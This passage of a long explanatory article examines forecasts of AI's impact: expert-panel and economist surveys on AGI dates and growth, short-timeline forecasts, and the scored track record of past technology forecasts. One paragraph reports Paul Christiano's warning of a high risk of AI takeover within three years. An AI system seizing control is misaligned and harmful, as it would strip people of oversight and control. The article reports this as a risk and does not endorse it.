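|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | 30% | 10 at most | 3 at most |
| 8 | 35% | 100 | 35 |
| 9 | 24% | 1,000 | 240 |
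| 10 | 11% | 10,000 | 1,100 |

The total is nearly 1,400 units, somewhat above level 9 and about twelve times the impact of a technology at the average level of 8.06. Four-fifths of the total comes from the 11% that experts put on level 10. If they had put 1% there and the other ten percentage points on level 8, the total would be below 400.

So the expected impact depends mostly on one small probability, for an event with almost no precedents. The average also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. It would be 11% whether every expert gave 11% or one in nine was certain of level 10 and the rest ruled it out. The 70% is more robust because it doesn't depend on how much larger a level-10 change would be.

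### When does the panel expect AGI?

The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Requiring this in every such occupation is demanding, but the price limit is looser than in the panel's other milestones. The system can cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, while the other milestones allow no more than a human's pay.

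The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

It would be easy to read this as an even chance of AGI by 2050, but the dates apply only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The year in which the overall chance reaches 50% is then around 2057. (This is approximate, because the median expert on one question needn't be the median expert on the other.)

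Experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040, but only about a 20% chance of becoming AGI by then. Part of the difference may come from comparing an average with a median, since a few very high answers raise an average much more. Some panellists may also believe that AI could rival agriculture in importance while still failing at a few professions. That's possible, but AI would also have to spread unusually fast to reach level 9 by 2040, given how long electricity took to change factories.

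Superforecasters also gave an earlier date than experts for a nearer milestone. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037. This is a little surprising, because superforecasters tend to be more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews an earlier tournament in which superforecasters were even more sceptical than experts about AI advances that then happened.

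### A question about other people's answers

The institute misinterpreted one of its panel's best-known results. Its survey described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for the world. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of that scenario happening.

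The share of votes a forecaster predicts for rapid progress doesn't tell us how likely she thinks rapid progress is, because forecasters with different beliefs can predict the same share. For example, one forecaster might see a 10% chance of rapid progress. She expects 80% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 17% to call progress rapid even if it doesn't, because the evidence will be ambiguous. Her predicted share is 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 17%, or about 23%. Another forecaster might see a 28% chance, also expect 80% of the panel to recognise rapid progress, and think hardly anyone will call progress rapid if it isn't. He would also predict about 23%.

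A reader pointed out this error in November 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the Forecasting Research Institute had announced the panel. The institute then corrected its report and its post, *Introducing LEAP*, which both now give the 23% as a predicted share of panellists. The blogger titotal, who had discussed the problem with the institute, published a full explanation of it.

The question asked about votes because no instrument can measure whether progress was "rapid", and the panel's later judgement provides an answer to score forecasts against. The AGI question also relies on the panel's judgement but avoids the problem, because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

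### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues used similar scenarios and asked for probabilities in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The scenarios described what AI could do by 2030, and respondents could assume that adoption would lag behind. A capability counted only if AI could exercise it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

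| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells | Cuts years of research to months or days |
| Freelance programming | Does half the jobs that take a person a day | Does almost all the jobs that take five days | Outperforms every freelancer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people do | Help in any home or factory |
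| Economists' probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters' probability | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |

Economists thus put the chance of at least moderate progress at about 61%. They then forecast US economic growth, first taking everything into account and then assuming rapid progress. The table gives the median forecast of average annual growth for two five-year periods.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
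|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' overall forecast of 2.5% growth is almost the same as the recent rate, but it still suggests that they expect AI to have some effect. America's population is ageing, and the two official long-range projections that Karger and colleagues use for comparison put growth in the late 2040s at 1.3% and 1.6%, about a percentage point lower than the economists' forecast.

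They also expected total factor productivity to grow by 1.5% a year in the late 2040s, up from about 1% in 2025. The typical economist is therefore forecasting a boost to productivity growth close to the internet's. The half-point gain is slightly smaller than the one the IT boom brought in the late 1990s, although these economists expect it to come much later.

The sample is weak because only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. Only two of the economists were in the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, but correcting for experience and location made little difference.

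### Why economists disagree

To compare disagreement about AI's progress with disagreement about its economic effects, Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each economist's forecasts and split the total variance in two:

total variance = average variance within each scenario + variance between the scenarios' averages

They then divided each part into how unsure individual economists were and how much the economists differed from one another. For growth in 2025–29, the results were:

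| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Individuals' uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Individuals' uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about economics was therefore roughly fifty times as large as disagreement about AI. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who had compared published forecasts in 2025 and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

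The result arises partly because the economists expected growth to differ little between the scenarios. The middle half of them put the chance of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%, a gap of about 13 percentage points. Since they expected rapid progress to add roughly one percentage point to growth, that gap changes the growth forecast by only about 0.13 points. For someone who expected rapid progress to bring 30% growth, the same gap would change the forecast by nearly four points. The calculation therefore describes these economists' beliefs well, but a group with more people who expected explosive growth could produce the opposite result.

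Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) did include such believers. The highest forecast it collects comes from simulations by Korinek and Suh, in which full automation within twenty years raises growth about tenfold, to 18% a year.

Some of the apparent disagreement about economics may also be disagreement about AI. Two people can both assume "rapid" progress while one imagines AI that only just meets the description and the other imagines superintelligence. Karger and colleagues accept this but think the effect was small, because most respondents who departed from the scenarios did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, asked in February 2026, put more weight on rapid progress but gave much the same economic forecasts, which also supports the view that the effect was small.

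### Are the growth forecasts too low?

In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, at no greater cost. Critics doubt that growth would be only 3.5% two decades later. By the survey's figures, rapid progress would make the American economy just 25% larger in 2050 than the overall forecast does. Even if firms had to keep every task in fixed proportions, they could produce 25% more by automating one-fifth of the work and moving the people who did it to the remaining tasks. AI that could do most work would seem to allow a much larger gain.

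GATE, Epoch AI's simulation of automation and growth, supports the critics. *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in the simulation passes 30% a year once AI has automated about 50 to 70% of tasks, well before full automation. The default setting implies an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6, higher than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, but growth still usually accelerates sharply with much tighter bottlenecks. The simulation puts this acceleration within its first five years, which Epoch AI itself considers far too soon to be plausible, so it is better evidence of how automation could affect growth than of when.

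The way the survey was presented may also have lowered the forecasts. Respondents entered their answers next to charts of past growth, which had hovered around 2 or 3% for decades and made 15% look implausible. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the charts may have anchored respondents to historical rates.

In the written explanations that Karger and colleagues summarise, economists most often argued that adoption takes time, pointing to the decades that passed before electricity, cars and computers raised productivity. They also said that power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and that trade wars, an ageing population and lower immigration would hold growth back. Several noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Some thought rapid AI progress could even reduce output by causing unrest or leading many people to stop working.

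Their other answers fit this account. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected generative AI to assist with only 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. The median forecast was also for the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million jobs. If many of the people AI replaces leave the workforce, the economy loses much of the gain from moving them to other work. Jones and Tonetti's formula, which assumes displaced workers add nothing elsewhere, gives a gain of less than a fifth from unlimited cognitive work, so 25% isn't absurd by that standard. But their calculation leaves out robots, which the rapid scenario includes.

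The case for a low growth forecast is strong for 2030, because firms would have had little time to adopt AI. It is much weaker for the late 2040s, when the economy would have had twenty years to adapt and AI would presumably have kept improving. Growth would stay at 3.5% for that long only if almost every obstacle to faster growth persisted, even though machines could do most of the work of removing it.

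The economists weren't very sure of the figure. Their median 80% range for growth in the late 2040s, if progress is rapid, ran from 1% to 7%, compared with 2.3% to 9.3% for AI experts. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a similar question in June and July 2026, covering all advanced economies. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected growth of 5% in 2050 if progress is rapid, more than double the 2% average of the past two decades, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. Explosive growth of 30% a year is far above the median forecast of every group in either survey.

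Low growth forecasts don't necessarily conflict with high ratings on Silver's scale. The American IT surge left output per hour only about 12% above trend, yet the internet reached level 8. Charles Jones expects modest growth effects for a decade or two, but he also thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, as Conversable Economist notes. Much of AI's value may never appear in output. The panel's experts guessed that, if progress is rapid, the average American chatbot user in 2030 would want about $1,500 to go without AI for a month. That is $18,000 a year, about what the median American valued search engines at in 2019.

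### AI researchers and the wording of questions

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and published the results in a journal in 2025. Answers to two similar questions gave median dates 69 years apart, 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

The question about occupations may have made the researchers picture a whole career as a surgeon or a judge, with all its responsibilities. It isn't clear which date better reflects what they believe. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the view of AI researchers is choosing one of two answers, and someone who wanted to sound cautious could just as fairly quote the other.

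Forecasts also depend on how the question is framed. A survey can ask how likely an achievement is by a given year, or in which year it will become 50% likely. The two questions should give consistent answers, but Sarma and colleagues report that this sort of change can shift the forecast date by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Because forecasts can change this much in a year, there is little reason to trust an exact date, but asking the same questions repeatedly shows which way opinion is moving. Developers have introduced reasoning models and agents since the 2023 survey, so its dates probably no longer represent what AI researchers think.

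Other methods had already produced earlier dates by the start of 2026. Sarma and colleagues report that central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power fell in the 2030s. On Metaculus, the expected wait for AGI had fallen from about fifty years to about five, counting from 2025. The wait shortened this much even under a definition that requires robotics, so forecasters choosing easier definitions can't alone explain the change.

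### The shortest timelines

The heads of the leading laboratories expect AGI much sooner than the panel does. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted it within five years. By early 2026, Sarma and colleagues were reporting a range of one to four years among laboratory leaders and other forecasters with short timelines.

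These executives have an interest in being believed. Their companies need investors to pay for data centres years before AI earns the money back, and a forecast of AGI in 2028 makes that easier than one of AGI in 2050. They also see unreleased models and internal research that outsiders don't. Neither fact shows whether their forecasts are right, so their past accuracy is a better guide. They have done fairly well lately. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that they were only slightly too optimistic, while most other forecasters underestimated the pace of progress.

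Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI with human feedback, has no such product to sell. Forbes Australia reported that he told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". A takeover would be a level-10 event on Silver's scale. Christiano has spent much of his career trying to prevent one, so he has expert knowledge, but the danger may also be more prominent in his mind. He gave no probability, and "high" could mean 10% for an event this serious. Still, his statement implies that he thinks AI capable of taking control could plausibly exist by 2029.

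The most specific forecast of a short timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect this in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

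Three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, then put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. They later changed their minds, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that happening by November at less than 4%.

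They then extrapolated several trends. The trends in the quality of AI's research judgement and in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does both gave dates in the second half of 2027. The trend in how much faster staff said AI made them gave mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7, gave an earlier date, February 2027, because it allows for AI speeding up its own improvement.

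These methods are less independent than they appear, because several depend on how fast AI was changing at one or two companies in 2026. The estimate behind the 1.7 is also imprecise, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. If the true figure was 1.3 and AI caused 80% of the speed-up, the multiplier would be about 1.2, which one version of the group's model assumes AI had already reached in May. In that case, there was no further acceleration over the summer and much less reason to move the date. If the true figure was 3, the date should have moved even more.

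Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned of possible errors, and couldn't determine why their model had been wrong. In the same post, they also argue that companies should pause or slow development, and an early date supports that argument. But they had published much the same model when it gave later dates, which makes it less likely that they chose the method to get an early one.

Lifland and colleagues' forecast differs from the panel's by far more than wording can explain. They give at least a 35% chance to automating all white-collar work by 2027, while the panel's spring answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The panel answered six months earlier, before METR's estimate and much of the year's progress, and some of its experts would probably give earlier dates now. Lifland and colleagues' forecast will have failed if AI research still needs large numbers of human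 researchers through 2027, but the panel's median can't be tested for decades.

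## How well have long-range technology forecasts turned out?

Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 yet, but researchers have scored many older forecasts that looked 20 or 30 years ahead. The share judged right ranges from 14% to 76% across reviews, and much of that gap comes from differences in what the reviewers counted as right.

| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as right | Share right |
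|---|---|---|---|
| 100 technical innovations, listed in 1967 | 33 | Judges thought it had materialised by 2000 | About 45% |
| Dated technology forecasts from many sources | 11 or more | It happened close to the stated year | 14% |
| 18 scenarios for mental health care, written in 1981 | 30 | It happened, or didn't, as predicted | 72% |
| 81 military technologies, predicted in the 1990s | 20–30 | A working system existed somewhere | 76% |
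| Non-fiction predictions by three science-fiction writers | 30 or more | Scorers thought it had come true | 32–47% |

### Expert lists from the 1960s

In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, of the RAND Corporation, polled panels of experts about the coming decades. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and can then revise their own. Their predictions included that reliable weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, and general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000.

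The forecast of "general immunisation" is as hard to score as the same study's "central data storage facility". Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed such forecasts for Open Philanthropy, points out that the term could mean one universal vaccine, which nobody has made, or widely available vaccines against several common diseases, which many countries had long before 2000. The Delphi method doesn't make such questions clearer, though it may improve a group's opinion.

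Three years later Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*. It lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale. The top two ratings were for predictions that had materialised, the middle rating was "Not Yet", and the bottom was "What were they thinking?" A forecast passed if its average rating was in the top two grades. Muehlhauser (2017) reports that about 45% passed.

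The judges gave their best ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to people's homes, and lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, missile defence and mining with nuclear explosives. When Albright sorted the list into nine fields, about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. He thinks this is because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967.

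Whether 45% is a good result depends on how sure Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, which could mean only that they thought most of the items had a decent chance. But they also listed 25 less likely innovations, which they called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser takes this to mean odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If they thought everything on the first list was likelier than everything on the second, they gave each of the first list's 100 items a better than 83% chance, and at least 83 or so should have come true.

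He concludes that they were hugely overconfident. His argument depends heavily on a vague phrase, but even if we read it charitably, as an average chance of 65%, about twenty fewer innovations occurred than that would imply.

### Whether it happened, and when

The lowest score in the table comes from a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which tested only timing. A forecast passed if its error was no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For example, a 1990 forecast that a technology would arrive in 2010 looked 20 years ahead, so it passed if the technology arrived between 2004 and 2016. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed this test, but only 14% of longer-range forecasts did.

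The drop is worse than it looks, because the rule allows larger errors for longer forecasts. A five-year forecast could miss by only a year and a half and still count as correct, while a 20-year forecast could miss by six years. Fye and colleagues also excluded forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers, so the 14% doesn't cover them.

Open Philanthropy funded a follow-up study of longer-range forecasts, which Mullins completed in 2018. The study treats every forecast as a claim that something will first happen in about a certain year, which can produce odd verdicts. One forecast, from 1972, was that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level that year was about 370, so the forecast was wrong. But the level reached 380 in about 2005, five years late on a 28-year horizon, so the forecast counts as right under Fye and colleagues' rule. Open Philanthropy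 found other problems with the data and advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, asked an easier question and got a much higher score. They took 81 forecasts of military technology, nearly all for 2020, from five sources written in the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists then judged whether each technology existed. A technology counted if at least one system anywhere in the world had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in experimental use. The judges could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. They made their judgments in 2018, so a few of the technologies still had time to arrive.

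| Type of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in direct view | 0.50 |

The first three, which deal mainly with information, average 0.87, while the other four, which deal mainly with physical effects, average 0.65. Albright found much the same split in forecasts made a generation earlier by different people.

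The 0.50 at the bottom is partly a result of Kott and Perconti combining sources that contradict each other. One forecast was that lasers wouldn't be available on ground or air vehicles, and another was that aircraft would carry lasers that could shoot down other aircraft. A second pair contradict each other in the same way about electromagnetic guns. These four are almost half of the nine forecasts in the category, and at most two of the four could be entirely right.

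The overall figure also has problems. Kott and Perconti excluded forecasts too vague to judge, which probably raised the figure, since vague wording and vague thinking tend to go together. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, changing "possible if research goes well" to "will be available", which probably lowered it.

### Strict and lenient judges

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had Arb Research score the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted people who had thought about future technology but whose fame didn't come from being right about it. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and hired contractors to help score the predictions it found. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. Arb's hit rates exclude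 unclear cases and near misses, and counting these as wrong or as right gives quite different figures.

| | Right | Wrong | Unclear or near miss | Arb's hit rate | Unclear counted as wrong | Unclear counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Asimov could thus have been right about a third of the time or more than half the time, even if every verdict is accepted, and people do dispute some of them. Around 1950 Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide radar network, run by an electronic "brain", would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this as right, apparently because planes have autopilots and the US Air Force has had an airborne command post. A reader objected that Heinlein had meant a central computer flying the planes. Arb changed its verdict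 to unclear, though the reader still thought the prediction was simply wrong.

People who broadly agreed about how air traffic control works therefore gave the prediction all three possible verdicts. The harshest seems best, since Heinlein himself wrote in 1980 that such a system "ought to be built".

*Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) sums up Arb's findings on the three writers as "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Other futurists have scored much lower under strict scoring, with about 10% for Patrick Dixon's *Futurewise* (1998) and 3% for roughly the first half of Michio Kaku's *Visions* (1997). Even the 10% includes predictions that came true for reasons other than Dixon's. For instance, he expected software to stay full of bugs because programmers would always be busy rewriting it for new chips. Strictness can't explain the whole gap, however, because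 the people and their predictions also differ.

Having an AI model score the predictions doesn't settle how accurate they were either. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had OpenAI's o1 model find and score the technology predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov. After he adjusted his instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, the two matched on seven of the ten predictions that both had listed. The model also found between 12 and 17 predictions in the same article, depending on the run. A newer model would probably be more consistent, but someone would still have to tell it how strictly to interpret the predictions.

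Karnofsky concludes that people often get 40 to 50% of interesting long-range predictions right but state them with far too much confidence. He has a stake in this conclusion, because he argues that AI could make this century the most important in history, and that argument is only worth making if long-range forecasts deserve some trust. Still, he is right that overconfidence and lack of foresight are separate faults, because a forecaster whose bold predictions come true half the time is useful to anyone who treats each one as having a 50% chance.

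### What a hit rate leaves out

Nobody can check a forecaster's calibration without stated probabilities, and Muehlhauser found that old forecasts almost never include any. At best they use words like "possibly" or "likely", which mean very different things to different people.

He also found that few studies had anything to compare the results with, such as a poll of educated people taken at the time or a simple extension of past trends. Such a comparison would show how hard the predictions were. Anyone can get a high hit rate with easy ones, such as that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. The 1981 scenarios for mental health care are a partial exception, because the forecasters expected nine of the 18 to happen and nine not to. They were right about 13. Guessing by coin toss would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time, so this is weak evidence of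 skill.

Arb tried to deal with the problem by rating each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). On predictions rated 4 or 5, Clarke was right 58% of the time, Asimov 48% and Heinlein 6%. The scorers made these ratings decades later, though, when it was hard to judge how strange a phone with a screen for reading documents would have seemed in 1964.

Most of the forecasters also had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check the forecasts. Even precisely worded forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million, but the two sources Mullins found for the true number disagreed substantially, and one of them covered only people aged 15 and over.

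### Borders and nuclear weapons

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose later research identified the superforecasters, ran a small long-range test that avoids most of these faults. In 1988 and 1997 he asked experts for the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked whether national borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

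They used the Brier score, which for one forecast is:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (If Kahn and Wiener were 90% sure of everything on their list and 45% of it came true, their average was about 0.45, much worse than saying 50% every time.)

On nuclear proliferation, specialists had an average score of 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092. These scores are less impressive than they look for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, because change was uncommon. Over 25 years, only 12% of the proliferation questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change. The fairest comparison is therefore with someone who always predicts no change.

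| Forecasters | On the right side of 50% | Always predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 96% | 92% |
| Others, on nuclear weapons | 94% | 94% |
| Border specialists | 90% | 87% |
| Others, on borders | 89% | 86% |

Most of the accuracy came from asking about subjects that change slowly. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that any long-range predictability they found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They chose these subjects deliberately, because they would have learned nothing from a test that nobody could pass.

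The nuclear specialists showed some skill. Over 10 and 25 years, they comfortably beat a baseline that used the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known beforehand. When they gave an event a probability above 50%, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Specialist knowledge of borders gave no such advantage, and as the forecast horizon lengthened, errors on borders grew two and a half times as fast. The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country.

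Forecasters also tended to raise their probabilities too little as the horizon grew. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in the next five years and the risk stays constant, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Forecasters who gave 10% or more for the first five years mostly gave lower long-range figures than this formula does. Some may have expected the risk to fall, but forecasters could easily make the same mistake with any technology that could arrive in any decade.

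Tetlock wrote that the accuracy of expert predictions "declined toward chance" by five years out, but Muehlhauser notes that the decline in Tetlock's early data was smaller than this suggests, and that hardly any ten-year forecasts had come due. Tetlock is still often quoted as having shown that expert predictions are no better than chance beyond five years. In his later tournaments, superforecasters were about as accurate a year before a question closed as they were four months before, while ordinary forecasters were no better than chance a year ahead.

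None of this can test a forecast of one enormous event. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an 11% chance of nuclear war within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. The specialists scored better only because there was no war, so their score doesn't show that their estimate was more sensible.

### Where extrapolation has worked

Forecasts that extend a measured trend have the best record, and researchers can test them on thousands of cases. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did so for the cost of many technologies, from transistors and solar panels to Japanese beer. They treat cost as a random walk with drift:

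y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n(t) is that year's random shock. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so a shock shifts the whole future path, instead of fading as costs return to a fixed line. The forecast for τ years ahead just continues the average change over the last *m* years:

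forecast of y(t + τ) = y(t) + (estimated μ) × τ

This goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks pile up, which adds τ to the expected squared error. The estimate of μ is also slightly off, and the forecast repeats that mistake every year, which adds τ²/*m*. Measured in typical yearly shocks, and leaving out a correction for small samples:

expected squared error = τ + τ²/m

| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 years of data | Typical error with 30 years of data |
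|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.8 |

Forecast error at first grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the forecast horizon. Once the horizon is longer than the period covered by the data, error in the estimated trend becomes the largest source of error, and the total grows almost in proportion to the horizon.

To test this, Farmer and Lafond went back to each past year in their data, forecast later costs from the previous five yearly changes, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. When they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the actual ones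 well at nearly every horizon.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast of solar panel prices has tested error margins. Prices fell by about 10% a year from 1980 to 2013, when they reached $0.82 per watt. If that trend continued, panels would cost about $0.15 per watt in 2030, in 2013 money. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. By contrast, experts on nuclear power underestimated its cost in the United States by a factor of about three for several decades.

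Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies but dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen over the whole record. One of the 13 was nuclear power, which got more expensive, and a forecaster in 1970 couldn't have known to leave it out. Their test therefore shows how far to trust a trend in a technology that keeps improving, but a forecaster also needs some reason to think it will.

Costs also fell slightly more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond about 11 years. Technologies that improved faster had larger shocks. The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than any other in the data, but its typical yearly shock was about as large as its average yearly improvement. Many trends that people use to forecast AI are very fast and only a few years old. If they behave like the costs in this study, extending them to 2028 is reasonable, but the uncertainty by 2040 is very large.

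Wright's law, a more sophisticated rule, links a technology's cost to experience instead of time, so that each doubling of total production cuts the cost by a fixed percentage. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that it forecasts only slightly better than extending the cost trend over time, and that the two methods usually miss in the same direction.

### Whether, when and with what consequences

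Forecasts of whether a technology will exist have been fairly accurate when the forecaster had a trend to follow. Those about computing, communication and sensing were right around 80 to 90% of the time at horizons of 20 to 33 years, while accuracy for most other technologies ranged from under a half to two-thirds. But the reviews that produced these figures start from lists of predictions, so they can't show how many important technologies the forecasters missed. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps their study's most profound limitation, since failing to foresee a weapon can be as damaging as preparing for one that never arrives.

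Forecasts of dates have been much less accurate. The only broad estimate is the 14% from Fye and colleagues, which allows a generous margin. TechCast, a project that forecasts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries, reports average errors of only three years in one direction and one year in the other for forecasts made ten years ahead. However, it covers technologies that are already emerging, and it seems to rely on expert opinion to decide when they have reached 30%.

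Hardly anyone has scored forecasts of technology's consequences. Kott and Perconti avoided them because judges find it much easier to agree on whether a technology works than on how much it has mattered. Arb's scorers separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture, so its data allow a rough comparison of the two.

| | Right about what technology could do | Right about its effects on the economy or culture |
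|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 73% (11 of 15) | 32% (12 of 37) |
| Clarke | 51% (85 of 167) | 40% (44 of 110) |
| Heinlein | 41% (14 of 34) | 19% (5 of 26) |

All three did worse at predicting the effects of technology. The samples are small, and predictions about culture may be harder to score as well as harder to make, but this result is to be expected because effects also depend on what people decide to do with a technology. Dixon, for example, correctly expected in 1998 that phone lines would keep getting cheaper, but wrongly concluded that people would have many of them at home by 2005. Predictions of AI's level on Silver's scale, or of economic growth in 2050, are also forecasts of effects, and they could easily be wrong even if every forecast about chips and capabilities is right.

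## How well have forecasts of AI turned out?

The first AI researchers, who began making forecasts in the 1950s, expected human-level machines decades too early. Since about 2021, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI's test results would improve, especially in mathematics. Bold predictions about jobs and transport, however, have continued to be too early.

### The early optimists

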